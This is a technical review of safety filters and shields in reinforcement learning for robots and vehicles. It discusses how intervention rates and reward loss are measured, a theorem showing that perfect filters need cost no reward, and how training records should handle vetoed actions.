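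Krasowski and colleagues call both this volume ratio and the share of altered steps an intervention rate, and they plot both on one axis. But the two move in opposite directions: the share of altered steps is near 0 when a layer rarely interferes, while the volume ratio is near 1 when a mask rarely restricts the agent. These two numbers therefore don't support their interpretation that replacement relies on its safety mechanism less than masking does.

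Subtracting the ratio from 1 would give a number that rises as the layer forbids more, but that number still would not be comparable to a count of interventions. In the car example, the exact safe set leaves out 18% of the square. A policy that proposed commands uniformly at random would have 18% of its proposals blocked there, while a policy that always proposed full speed would have all of them blocked. The volume depends on the layer and the states that the agent visits, but not on which actions the policy would choose without the layer. The probability that the policy gave to forbidden actions before masking would be closer to a count. It was 0.5 in the earlier example of a mask that ruled out driving forward.

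### Chattering

During chattering, control switches back and forth between the policy and the layer. Each correction moves the robot back to where the policy's next proposal is safe, and the policy then steers it towards the boundary again. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) warns that such switching can be hard on actuators and can keep the controls at their extremes for much of the time. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that it could be unsafe, because a filter's guarantee rests on a model of the robot that may be inaccurate for rapid changes of command that nobody tried when fitting it.

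One cause is that an ordinary projection filter minimises only the current correction, so it intervenes only when it must. This can leave less room for later corrections. Krasowski and colleagues found that moving an action just to the edge of the safe set often left a small safe set at the next step, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink it until very little remained. Intervening late also leaves no margin for the time between checks. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), a filter that switched to its fallback at the last moment let the system slightly enter the obstacles because the computation used a finite grid and finite time steps.

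The filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues propose considers later corrections too. At each step, it simulates what the controller would do over the next $M$ steps and chooses a safe sequence of actions that minimises

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^{\,j}\, \lVert \hat a_j - a_j \rVert^2$$

Here $a_j$ is the action the simulation predicts the controller will propose $j$ steps ahead, and $\hat a_j$ is the action the filter plans to execute. Setting $M = 1$ gives the ordinary filter.

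The tests used a small Crazyflie drone with a hand-designed controller. The target path swung 1.5 m to either side, but the constraints kept the drone within 0.75 m of the centre and below 0.5 m/s. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each. One version of the ordinary filter also penalises changes in command, a common way to smooth motion.

| Filter | Steps corrected | Root of total effort (m) | Largest correction (m) | Rate of change of commands (m/s) |
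|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $M = 1$ | 76 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 30.26 |
| Ordinary with smoothing penalty | 299 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 15.86 |
| Ten steps ahead, $M = 10$ | 194 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 6.18 |

When the filter looked ten steps ahead, the intervention rate rose from 15% to 39%, but every other measure improved. Near the boundary, the drone's back-and-forth motion shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. An experimenter who compared only intervention rates would have preferred the filter that made the drone shake more.

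The smoothing penalty led to the most corrections because it also applies when the drone is in no danger. In a separate simulation, the controller moved a cart along a safe but rapidly changing path. The filter with the penalty altered the controller's commands and pulled the cart off the path, while the ordinary and multi-step filters did not intervene.

*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* proposes another remedy, which is to blend in some of the fallback's action before it is strictly necessary. Under a strict count, almost every step would then be an intervention, however slight the blending.

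### Paying early to avoid later corrections

Simulating the controller with $M = 10$ made the filter take about 60% longer per step than the ordinary one. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to estimate future corrections.

The quantity that the network learns is the *intervention cost-to-go*, the smallest total effort that the filter will need from a state onwards if it always respects the safety constraints. Write $W(s)$ for the network's estimate. Suppose the controller proposes $a$ in state $s$, and the filter considers executing $\hat a$, which would lead to state $s'$. The filter computes

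$$r(\hat a) = \lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 + W(s') - W(s)$$

This is the effort spent now plus the change in the effort still to come. If $W$ were exact, the best choice would have $r = 0$, and any other safe action would have a positive $r$ equal to the extra effort it causes in the long run. The filter then solves

$$\min_{\hat a \text{ safe}} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\max\big(0,\; r(\hat a) - \eta\big)^2$$

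where $\lambda$ sets how much the long-run excess matters and $\eta$ is a tolerance. The search covers only safe actions, so a poor estimate $W$ can waste effort but cannot make the filter accept an unsafe action. That guarantee still needs an accurate model of the motion and at least one safe action in every safe state.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. In one run, the quadrotor started from rest about 7 m before the first obstacle. The controller's first command was safe, so an ordinary filter passed it with no immediate effort. But $r$ was 2.04 for that command, so passing it would add about 2 units of effort later. The new filter used 0.72 units of effort to alter the command, which lowered the estimated future effort by 0.70. Over the 90-step run, total effort fell from 218.0 with the ordinary filter to 93.6 with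 the new one, and the smallest clearance from an obstacle grew from 6 cm to 22 cm. The best solution found by offline optimisation needed 74.4 units of effort.

Over 100 test starts, mean effort fell by 49.5%, from 200.5 to 101.3, and it fell in every case. Two more networks, trained from different random initialisations, reduced it by 50.6% and 49.2%. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead at run time lowered the mean further, to 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step instead of 3.3. Every run was safe and reached the goal.

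This effort is a sum of squares, so a 49.5% fall corresponds to a fall of about 29% in the units of the drone experiment. The fall in that experiment was 31%, so the two improvements are similar in size despite the very different reported percentages.

The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the result does not show that the network works in new surroundings. The network also estimates future corrections to one fixed controller, but a reinforcement learning policy changes as it trains, so the estimate would have to change with it.

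### Catches, misses and false alarms

Preventive corrections change actions that were still safe, and so do plain mistakes by the layer. The intervention rate adds both to the dangerous actions that the layer stops. To separate them, let $p$ be the share of steps on which the policy proposes an unsafe action. Let $h$ be the share of unsafe proposals that the layer catches, and $f$ the share of safe proposals that it changes anyway. On a fraction $p$ of steps the layer intervenes with frequency $h$, and on the remaining $1 - p$ with frequency $f$, so

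$$\text{rate} = p\,h + (1-p)\,f$$

Very different situations can give the same rate:

| | Reckless policy, precise layer | Careful policy, nervous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals, $p$ | 10% | 1% |
| Share of those caught, $h$ | 90% | 90% |
| Safe proposals changed, $f$ | 1% | 9.09% |
| Intervention rate | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Interventions on unsafe proposals | 91% | 9% |
| Missed unsafe actions, share of all steps | 1% | 0.1% |

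Both policies have an intervention rate of 9.9%, but they need different fixes. The reckless policy gets ten times as many unsafe actions past its layer, so the designer should train a better policy or a layer that misses less. With the careful policy, most interventions are needless, so the designer should work on reducing the layer's false alarms.

A low rate isn't necessarily good. A layer that detects nothing has $h = f = 0$ and an intervention rate of zero. A perfect layer has $h = 1$ and $f = 0$, so its rate is $p$, which measures the policy's behaviour rather than the layer's quality. When unsafe proposals are rare, even a small $f$ can make most interventions false alarms. With $p = 0.1\%$, $h = 100\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the rate is 1.1%, and about ten in eleven interventions are false alarms.

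The formula also assumes that the layer replaces each unsafe proposal it catches with a safe action. A learned layer may swap one unsafe action for another, which raises the rate without preventing an unsafe action. A single missed action can also add more than one unit of cost, because a car that enters a hazard at speed may stay in it for many steps.

To estimate $p$, $h$ and $f$, an experimenter has to know which proposals were unsafe. That usually requires a reliable model or a simulator that can replay each proposal from the same state. The task is easier when the policy is safe without any layer, because then $p = 0$ and the intervention rate equals $f$. Kim and colleagues ran such a test on a simulated highway, where the car's own lane was clear but traffic in the next lane could still trigger a less discerning filter. Gatekeeper never intervened, and the car completed the task. Backup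 CBF intervened on 39.2% of steps and model predictive shielding on 32.5%. Those interventions were essentially all false alarms, since driving straight on would have been safe.

Total effort needs the same care. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, report it together with the share of steps that violate a constraint. They compared two learned filters, an ordinary neural network and a network built to imitate the steps of an optimisation solver. They added noise to a controller's commands to vary how dangerous the commands were.

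In a pole-balancing task with mild noise, the controller caused no violations without a filter, so any correction was unnecessary. The ordinary network filter used 10.51 units of effort and the solver-like filter used 0.15. In a simpler point-mass task with strong noise, the ordinary network used less effort than the solver-like filter, 2.88 against 4.50, but it left violations on 17.67% of steps, while the solver-like filter left none. The ordinary network's lower effort was not an advantage here, because it missed needed corrections.

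### Computing corrections without applying them

When the layer is active, every correction changes the states the policy encounters next, so the log depends on both the policy and the layer. A *shadow measurement* removes this feedback by recording the correction the layer would make at each step while sending the policy's original action to the environment.

In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) used this method on simulated connected vehicles crossing a four-way intersection. They trained policies with three kinds of safety reward. One penalised short distances, and another a short time to collision. The third, which they proposed, used a safety filter's constraint on how quickly the gap to another vehicle or the road edge may shrink. They then computed how strongly that filter would correct each trained policy, which they call the activation degree.

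| Safety reward | Total reward of best policy | Activation degree of that policy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter constraint | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Distance | 4.5 | 10.0% |
| Time to collision | 7.7 | 1.9% |

The percentages measure how large the filter's corrections would be, not how often it would intervene, so 10.0% does not mean that the filter would act on one step in ten. Xu and Alrifaee don't state what magnitude would count as 100%. The figures do show that the best distance-based policy would need nearly eight times as much correction as the best policy trained on the filter constraint. Some of that difference is expected, because the measurement uses the same constraint that the second policy was trained on.

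Even a shadow measurement that counted steps could differ greatly from a rate logged with the layer active. Suppose the car drives straight through a hazard and makes 20 unsafe proposals in a 1,000-step episode, for a shadow rate of 2%. With the layer on, the car stops at the edge of the hazard at step 100. If the policy keeps proposing to go forward, the layer intervenes on the remaining 900 steps and the rate is 90%. In the intersection study, a vehicle that collided restarted at an entry to the intersection. This also cut short a dangerous approach that an active filter might have had to correct repeatedly.

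Shadow measurement can also give a higher rate than an active layer would. Without protection, a policy can reach states that the layer would have kept it out of, including some where no safe action exists and the correction is undefined. A single early correction might have prevented the whole episode. Shadow measurement is therefore better for comparing policies, and a rate logged with the layer active is better for describing the combination of policy and layer that will run. Shadow measurement also lets every unsafe action through, so it is a method for simulators.

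The result of a shadow measurement depends on how far ahead the filter checks. The constraint in the intersection study covers only the next time step, so it may not rule out an action until a collision is close. In their later study, Xu and colleagues compared rewards based on a one-step constraint with rewards based on a constraint that predicts the vehicles' motion until all of them have braked to a standstill. On the training maps and without a filter, policies trained with the one-step constraint collided 0.71 times per kilometre, compared with 0.05 for those trained with the longer prediction. A policy trained with a one-step constraint can therefore still drive into situations that end in a crash, and a shadow measurement based on that constraint could miss the actions that led there.

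## Where does the reward loss come from, and can it be zero?

The same agent can show a large reward loss, a small one or even a gain, depending on the baseline. Suppose the car earns an average return of 65 with its veto layer on, the best policy with no safety constraint earns 100, and the best policy that never breaks the constraint earns 80. The reward loss is then 35 against the best unconstrained policy and 15 against the best safe one. The baseline can also be the car's own policy with the layer switched off. That policy might earn 90 by driving through hazards, which makes the loss 25, or it might get stuck against an obstacle and earn 30, in which case the layer seems to add 35.

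The best safe policy is the fairest baseline for judging a veto layer, because a layer that works always removes the reward an agent can earn only by driving unsafely.

### Three parts of the loss

One more number separates the layer's faults from the learner's. Write

- $J_{\text{free}}$ for the highest return that any policy can earn,
- $J_{\text{safe}}$ for the highest return that a safe policy can earn,
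- $J_{\text{layer}}$ for the highest return that any policy can earn when its actions pass through this particular layer, and
- $J$ for the return that the trained agent actually earned behind the layer.

The total loss is then a sum of three differences:

$$J_{\text{free}} - J = (J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{safe}}) + (J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{layer}}) + (J_{\text{layer}} - J)$$

If $J_{\text{layer}} = 70$ in the example, the 35 lost points divide as follows:

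| Part of the loss | Calculation | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the constraint | 100 − 80 = 20 | A looser constraint or a different task |
| Overblocking | 80 − 70 = 10 | A more permissive layer |
| Incomplete learning | 70 − 65 = 5 | More or better training |

The loss from the constraint is never negative, because $J_{\text{free}}$ is the most reward any policy can earn, safe or not. The loss from incomplete learning is never negative either, apart from sampling noise, because no trained policy can beat the best one available behind the layer. So if the layer lets no violations through, the total loss is zero only when some safe policy earns as much as the best unconstrained one, the layer leaves such a policy available, and training finds it.

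Researchers can usually measure only $J$ directly. But the return of any safe policy is a lower bound on $J_{\text{safe}}$, so it can show that some of a loss was avoidable. *FAITH* gives an example with a simulated humanoid that follows walking commands while keeping out of protected areas. An unfiltered policy had a return of 2,428 and stayed safe in 80.37% of episodes. A filter based on a simplified model of the robot's motion raised the share of safe episodes to 99.95% but lowered the return to 2,182. The FAITH method had the same share of safe episodes and a return of 2,365.

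A policy that is almost always safe can therefore earn at least 2,365, so the safety constraint doesn't account for about 183 of the 246 points lost with the simpler filter. Those points may have been lost because the filter blocked safe actions or because learning was incomplete, since the policy used with that filter had been trained without it.

### How violations make a layer look cheap

The overblocking term can be negative if a layer lets some violations through, because a policy behind it can then collect reward that no safe policy could. Suppose a leaky layer in the car example has $J_{\text{layer}} = 95$ and the trained agent earns 90. The overblocking term is 80 − 95 = −15. The total loss is 10, compared with 35 for the layer that works, so the leaky layer looks much better if reward loss is the only measure.

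A layer can also block harmless actions and miss harmful ones. If the first error lowers the reward by 10 points and the second raises it by 10, the term is zero even though the layer makes both errors. The term therefore measures overblocking properly only when the layer lets no violations through.

*FAITH* includes a problem simple enough that the best safe controller can be computed exactly. The controller sets the acceleration of an object on a line. The object must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away, so safety and reward conflict. The table compares the best safe controller with policies trained with the PPO algorithm behind different filters. The safe share covers only starting states from which the object could be kept within the limit.

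| Controller | Return | Safe episodes | Loss against best safe controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% | 0 |
| PPO with exact filter | −219.40 | 100% | 0.03 |
| PPO with FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% | 1.27 |
| PPO with simplified filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% | 22.02 |
| PPO with simplified filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% | −31.91 |

With the exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 of the best safe return, so it can learn this task almost perfectly. Most of the 22-point loss with the cautious setting therefore probably comes from overblocking. The simplified filter ignores the limit on acceleration, and a few episodes failed even with its cautious setting.

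With the loose setting, the agent scored 31.91 points more than the best safe controller and violated the constraint in every episode. The constraint therefore lowers the highest achievable reward in this problem by at least 31.91 points.

### A theorem about perfect filters

Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that overblocking can be zero, and they published a revised version of the paper in 2026. Their theorem is about perfect filters, which turn every proposal into a safe action and leave safe proposals unchanged. An agent that trains behind such a filter is in effect learning in a *filtered environment*, where proposing $a$ has the consequences of executing $\phi(s,a)$:

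$$P_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a) = P(\cdot \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The theorem has three parts:

1. The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. If an algorithm converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules and bounded rewards, it also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a policy's value in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then the same policy run through the same filter is safe, and its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

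As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the third part gives $J_{\text{layer}} = J_{\text{safe}}$.

The main assumption is that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time. Every episode must also start in $\Omega^*$, the region where the agent can stay safe forever. The environment's rules and rewards must stay fixed, rewards must be bounded, and later rewards must be discounted. Some technical conditions must also hold so that the expectations are well defined. The convergence claim also requires that the algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold when the filter is in place.

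### Why the proof works

Let $V(s)$ be an estimate of the best discounted return from state $s$. An improved estimate takes the best action now and adds the discounted estimate for the next state. In the filtered environment, this update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\phi V)(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)] \big\}$$

and for safe policies in the original environment it is

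$$(\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} V)(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] \big\}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the set of safe ones. The first formula searches over all proposals and the second only over safe actions, but the two searches cover the same executed actions. No proposal leads to an unsafe action, and the policy can get any safe action by proposing it. The two updates are therefore identical.

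Each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the optimal value whatever the starting estimate. Identical updates converge to the same value, so the best value in the filtered environment equals the best safe value in the original one.

A trained policy has the same value in the filtered environment as it does when run through the filter in the original environment. The agent executes the same actions with the same probabilities in both cases, so the distribution of rewards and next states is also the same.

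By the same argument, an imperfect layer can lower or raise $J_{\text{layer}}$. In the earlier car example, the mask allowed only commands with both components between −0.4 and 0.4, so it blocked the safe command (0.9, −0.1). If the best safe policy needs that command, the mask can make $J_{\text{layer}}$ lower than $J_{\text{safe}}$. A leaky layer adds unsafe actions to the search, which can make $J_{\text{layer}}$ higher than $J_{\text{safe}}$.

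$J_{\text{layer}}$ does not depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe proposal. A perfect filter that brakes hard has the same $J_{\text{layer}}$ as one that makes the smallest possible correction, but the choice of replacement can affect how easily the agent learns.

### What a perfect filter leaves

In the example with returns of 100, 80, 70 and 65, a perfect filter would raise the 70 to 80. The constraint would still reduce the return by 20, a loss the theorem doesn't cover because it compares the agent only with other safe policies. When Oh and colleagues write that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent", they mean performance among policies that never fail.

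Incomplete learning also remains a source of lost reward. The theorem guarantees that a good policy in the filtered environment is good in the original one, but not that an agent will find one in a given number of steps. Markgraf and colleagues note that agents with continuous states and actions rarely find optimal policies.

Learning can stall, for instance, because projection filters cause action aliasing, where different proposed actions lead to the same executed action. Suppose the car is close to its goal, so the best command is a gentle (0.2, 0.2), but the policy proposes full speed. If the filter maps slightly slower proposals to the same executed action, a network that predicts returns accurately will give them all the same value, and its gradient won't push the policy to slow down. The policy may then never move towards the best command, even though it is available.

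Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated this on one fixed state of a quadrotor task. After 50 updates, the policy was still proposing unsafe actions, and projecting them would not have produced the best safe action. But in full training runs, they saw no convergence failures when the filter was part of the environment. They suggest errors in the learned return estimates can help, because an inaccurate estimate need not be flat. Penalties for proposing unsafe actions can also restore a slope, as the next section explains.

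### Tolerating a small risk

The theorem requires a constraint that rules out failure entirely. If the constraint instead allows failure up to some probability, a perfect filter may not exist. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proved that no shield can guarantee such a limit for every policy and leave every safe policy unchanged.

In their counterexample, the wind blows a drone into a left or a right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the constraint allows a crash probability of at most 0.5. A policy that takes only the left shortcut or only the right one crashes half the time, which meets the limit. A policy that takes the shortcut in whichever corridor it enters always crashes, exceeding the limit.

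When the drone is in the left corridor, the shield cannot detect what the policy would have done in the right one. Allowing both shortcuts lets the reckless policy exceed the limit, but blocking one interferes with a policy that was within it. A shield designed before anyone knows the task may therefore block the shortcut that leads to the reward, making $J_{\text{layer}}$ lower than $J_{\text{safe}}$.

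Heck and colleagues offer weaker alternatives. A pessimistic shield is built on worst-case assumptions about the paths it can't observe. It keeps the guarantee, but in their tests it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no added risk. A saturated shield also keeps the guarantee, but would break it by allowing any further policy. In the drone example, one saturated shield allows the left shortcut and another allows the right. Heck and colleagues also give a method for building such a shield gradually from logs of past behaviour, though a permissive one can need very large logs.

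### The Safety-Gymnasium test

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with the Car robot on two tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a fixed goal inside a square wall and must avoid four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle and must stay inside the wall. They trained each agent with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

Oh and colleagues built two filters from the same learned fallback policy. The *value-based* filter uses a neural network to assess whether the situation is safe and hands control to the fallback if it is not. The *rollout-based* filter, a backup-based filter like those described earlier, simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and requires the car to come almost to a stop. Stopping is safe in these tasks, so they could prove that this filter prevents violations.

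The filtered agents learned with SAC, a standard algorithm. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where each episode ended at the first violation. The other was CPO, a constrained algorithm.

The rollout-based filter had no violations during training on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, the two filtered agents had nearly identical returns. CPO's return was much lower after the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had a clearly higher return than the others, while the agent with the value-based filter roughly matched unfiltered SAC.

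These results show that filtered training can work well in practice, but they do not directly test the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The value-based filter lets violations through. The rollout-based filter may overblock, as backup-based filters can, and its guarantee depends on predicting the car's motion correctly, which is much easier in simulation than on a real robot.

The unfiltered SAC agent's return doesn't measure $J_{\text{free}}$ either, because its episodes end at a violation. Losing all later reward penalises unsafe behaviour but takes nothing from a policy that stays safe, so the best return available to this agent is at least $J_{\text{safe}}$. The safe, filtered agent earned more on Circle, so unfiltered SAC must have fallen short of the best return it could have earned. The gain came from better learning, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the filter removing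 unproductive exploration near the wall.

The constraint itself probably also takes away little reward in these tasks, because the circle lies inside the wall and, as Oh and colleagues note, the shortest path to the goal often avoids the obstacles. The walls, pillars and goal stayed in the same places, and only the car's starting position varied. The standard Safety Gym tasks change the layout before every episode, so a filter for them would have to work in new layouts.

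Some details of the comparison favour the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps before training the task policy, and the violation counts cover only the task policy's training. They tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, but they ran CPO as released. CPO's network also had 64 neurons per layer, compared with 256 for SAC, although they describe model capacity as identical across methods. None of this affects the theorem, and their 2026 version comes with public code, so other researchers can vary these choices.

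### The case that filters hinder learning

Oh and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that filtering limits the performance a policy can reach, and they cite four works for that view. At least three of them describe real losses, but under conditions that the theorem excludes.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that the nearest safe action need not be the best safe action. Suppose the value of a car command is

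$$Q(a_1,a_2) = -4(1-a_1)^2 - (1-a_2)^2$$

so full speed is best and the left motor matters more. If safe commands add up to at most 0.8, projecting (1.0, 1.0) gives (0.4, 0.4), with a value of −1.80. The best safe command is (0.76, 0.04), with a value of about −1.15. A policy that learned to want full speed and met the filter only afterwards would lose the difference at every such step.

That loss disappears if the policy learns to propose (0.76, 0.04), which a perfect filter passes unchanged. Gros and colleagues look for ways to reach the optimum with projection. They recommend choosing the highest-valued safe action instead of projecting for methods that learn action values, and they derive corrections to the learning signal for methods that adjust the policy directly.

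Their warning applies most clearly to filters added after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, one four-legged robot attacks a line and another defends it. Adding a learned filter to one trained baseline cut its win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and left its share of safe episodes at about 69%. In a symmetric version of the game, the same change moved the baselines' win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, some up and some down. In *FAITH*, a car on the Circle task earned 19.20 when its policy was trained through the filter, but 8.96 when the policy didn't learn from the filter's effects.

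*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a mistake in how some agents learn from a shield. The shield rejects proposed actions until the policy picks a safe one, but the learning algorithm treats the accepted action as if the policy had chosen it freely. In the earlier masking example, blocking the way forward raised the probability of turning left from 0.3 to 0.6 and of turning right from 0.2 to 0.4. If both turns earn the same return, learning should favour neither. But a basic update that uses the original probabilities will on average make left, already the more likely turn, even more likely.

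Yang and colleagues conclude that such an agent can miss the best policy even with perfect information about safety. They fix this by computing the update from the shielded probabilities. The theorem instead avoids the problem by assuming that the experimenter records the action the policy proposed and treats the filter's response as part of the environment. It therefore doesn't apply when an experimenter stores the executed action and updates the policy as if it had proposed that action, even if the filter is perfect.

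The remaining two works are a paper by Koller and colleagues on learning-based predictive control and *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020). *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* suggests that better verification methods could allow more expressive shields, which could improve the agent's performance by reducing overblocking. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees no loss only when the layer is permissive enough.

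## How does training with the layer change reward and interventions?

When a veto layer is on, policies trained with it usually earn more reward than policies trained without it. Policies trained with the layer can also learn to propose fewer actions that it rejects. Both effects depend on what the learning algorithm receives after a veto, when the executed action differs from the proposed one.

### Four ways to record a veto

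Suppose the car proposes (1.0, 1.0) near a hazard and the layer projects this to (0.4, 0.4), as in the earlier example. The car moves, earns a reward $r$ and reaches a new state. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records of this step that a learning algorithm could use:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (1.0, 1.0) | $r$ |
| Proposed action with penalty | (1.0, 1.0) | $r - w$ |
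| Executed action | (0.4, 0.4) | $r$ |
| Both, as two entries | (1.0, 1.0) and (0.4, 0.4) | $r - w$ and $r$ |

All four store the state the car actually reached. The penalty $w$ can be a constant, but *Safety Filtering While Training*, by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, also lists penalties proportional to the correction and penalties designed for a particular filter. Of the 17 general-purpose replacement and projection methods in Krasowski and colleagues' survey, six use the penalty, five store the proposed action alone and two store the executed action.

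The choice matters most for *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from actions the current policy has just chosen. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and it compares the action's probability under the new and old policies. This comparison assumes that the old policy chose the action. If the record contains (0.4, 0.4), which the policy may almost never choose, the assumption is false. Storing the proposed action keeps the assumption true, and the layer's effect then appears in the reward and the next state.

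*Off-policy* algorithms such as DQN, TD3 and SAC estimate the value of actions from stored experience, whatever policy produced it. The executed action, (0.4, 0.4), is valid data for them because it did lead to the stored reward. But if only that action is stored, the algorithm gets no data on what happens after it proposes (1.0, 1.0). It has to guess the value of that command, and if the guess is too high, the policy will keep proposing the command. Storing both actions provides the missing data.

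Storing only the proposed action has a different weakness, the action aliasing described earlier. The proposals (1.0, 1.0) and (0.7, 0.7) earn the same reward, although the first is further from safe. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction subtracts $0.85w$ for the first and $0.42w$ for the second, so the policy earns more reward by moving towards the safe set. A constant penalty subtracts the same amount for both, so it helps only if the policy's random variation produces some safe proposals for comparison.

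### A controlled comparison

Krasowski and colleagues compared layers and records on two tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright. In the other, a simulated drone that moves only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They ran ten seeds each of TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, with continuous and discrete actions. Every layer used the same precomputed set of safe states, so the layers detected danger in the same way but changed actions differently. In the main comparison, the replacement layer substituted a random verified action.

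On the drone task, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking when only the proposed action was stored. It also had the lowest reported intervention rate, although the figure for masking isn't comparable because it is a ratio of volumes. All the layers prevented every violation, while the unprotected agents still had some after training converged.

With both replacement and projection, the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate of the four records. The penalised agents also beat the average of the unprotected ones, but that average includes some slow learners. Unprotected TD3 converged much faster than the other four unprotected agents, so the result doesn't show that a penalised agent beats the best unprotected one.

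Storing the executed action improved results with projection on the drone task but worsened them with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the stored action itself. The harm was clearest with PPO, as expected for an on-policy algorithm.

On the pendulum, PPO had trouble with the executed action under projection too. The table gives the trained policies' average reward and intervention rate over 30 episodes with the projection layer on.

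| Record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.06 / 0% | −0.15 / 3% | −0.07 / 0% |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.07 / 0% | −0.14 / 0% | −0.08 / 0% |
| Executed action | −1.14 / 76% | −0.52 / 28% | −0.07 / 0% |
| Both | −0.07 / 0% | −0.09 / 0% | −0.07 / 0% |

When only the executed action was stored, the layer still had to correct the continuous version of PPO on about three in four steps at the end of training. TD3, which is off-policy, did equally well with every type of record. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and storing the executed action only for off-policy algorithms.

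The ranking of the layers is less certain than the advice about records. The masking method could use only a centred box of actions, and small numerical errors sometimes left the projection layer with no solution. Better versions of either might close the gap. Both tasks also involve holding a system steady, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

### Why low intervention and high reward go together

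Krasowski and colleagues found that a lower intervention rate often coincided with a higher reward. Skill at the task can produce both, so the correlation would appear even if vetoes didn't reduce reward. It therefore doesn't show that preventing vetoes would raise reward. The drone earns most at its hover point, which lies inside the safe set. A policy that has learned to hover there earns a high reward and needs little correction. A clumsy policy drifts towards the edge of the set, where it earns less because it is far from the hover point and also triggers the layer.

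The penalty's success doesn't show how much reward a veto loses either, because a penalty changes the training signal and can improve the policy's behaviour in unrelated ways. A better test would keep the policy fixed, vary the number of vetoes and measure the reward. One study of shielding comes close to this.

### Adding the layer during training or afterwards

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball. The method divides the possible states into small cells and simulates each action from a few points in every cell to find where it could lead. The shield then allows only actions that keep the system in safe cells. Because the simulations can miss a possible outcome, the shield is not proven safe. With enough sample points, though, an agent choosing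 random actions behind the bouncing-ball shield had no safety violations in a million episodes.

Brorholt and colleagues then compared two ways of using the shield. Some agents trained with it and could choose only from the actions it allowed, so it acted as a mask. Others trained without it, and the shield corrected their actions only at deployment. Across five systems, including a voltage converter and an oil pump, the agents trained with the shield performed better.

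The most detailed figures come from a cruise control task, in which a car must follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The score is a task cost, separate from safety, where lower is better. When the late shield blocks an action, several allowed actions may remain, so Brorholt and colleagues tried four rules for choosing among them.

| Use of the shield | Task cost | Interventions |
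|---|---|---|
| After training, random allowed action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, action that minimises interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, action that minimises task cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, action the policy rates highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training | 6,912 | Not applicable |

The first four rows use the same trained policy, so they provide the test that the drone experiment lacked. Compared with a random choice, the rule that minimised interventions cut them by 15% but raised task cost by 3.7%, while the rule that minimised task cost lowered it by 5.3% but raised interventions by 29%. The effects on task cost are small and come from one policy on one task, but they show that fewer vetoes don't always mean better performance.

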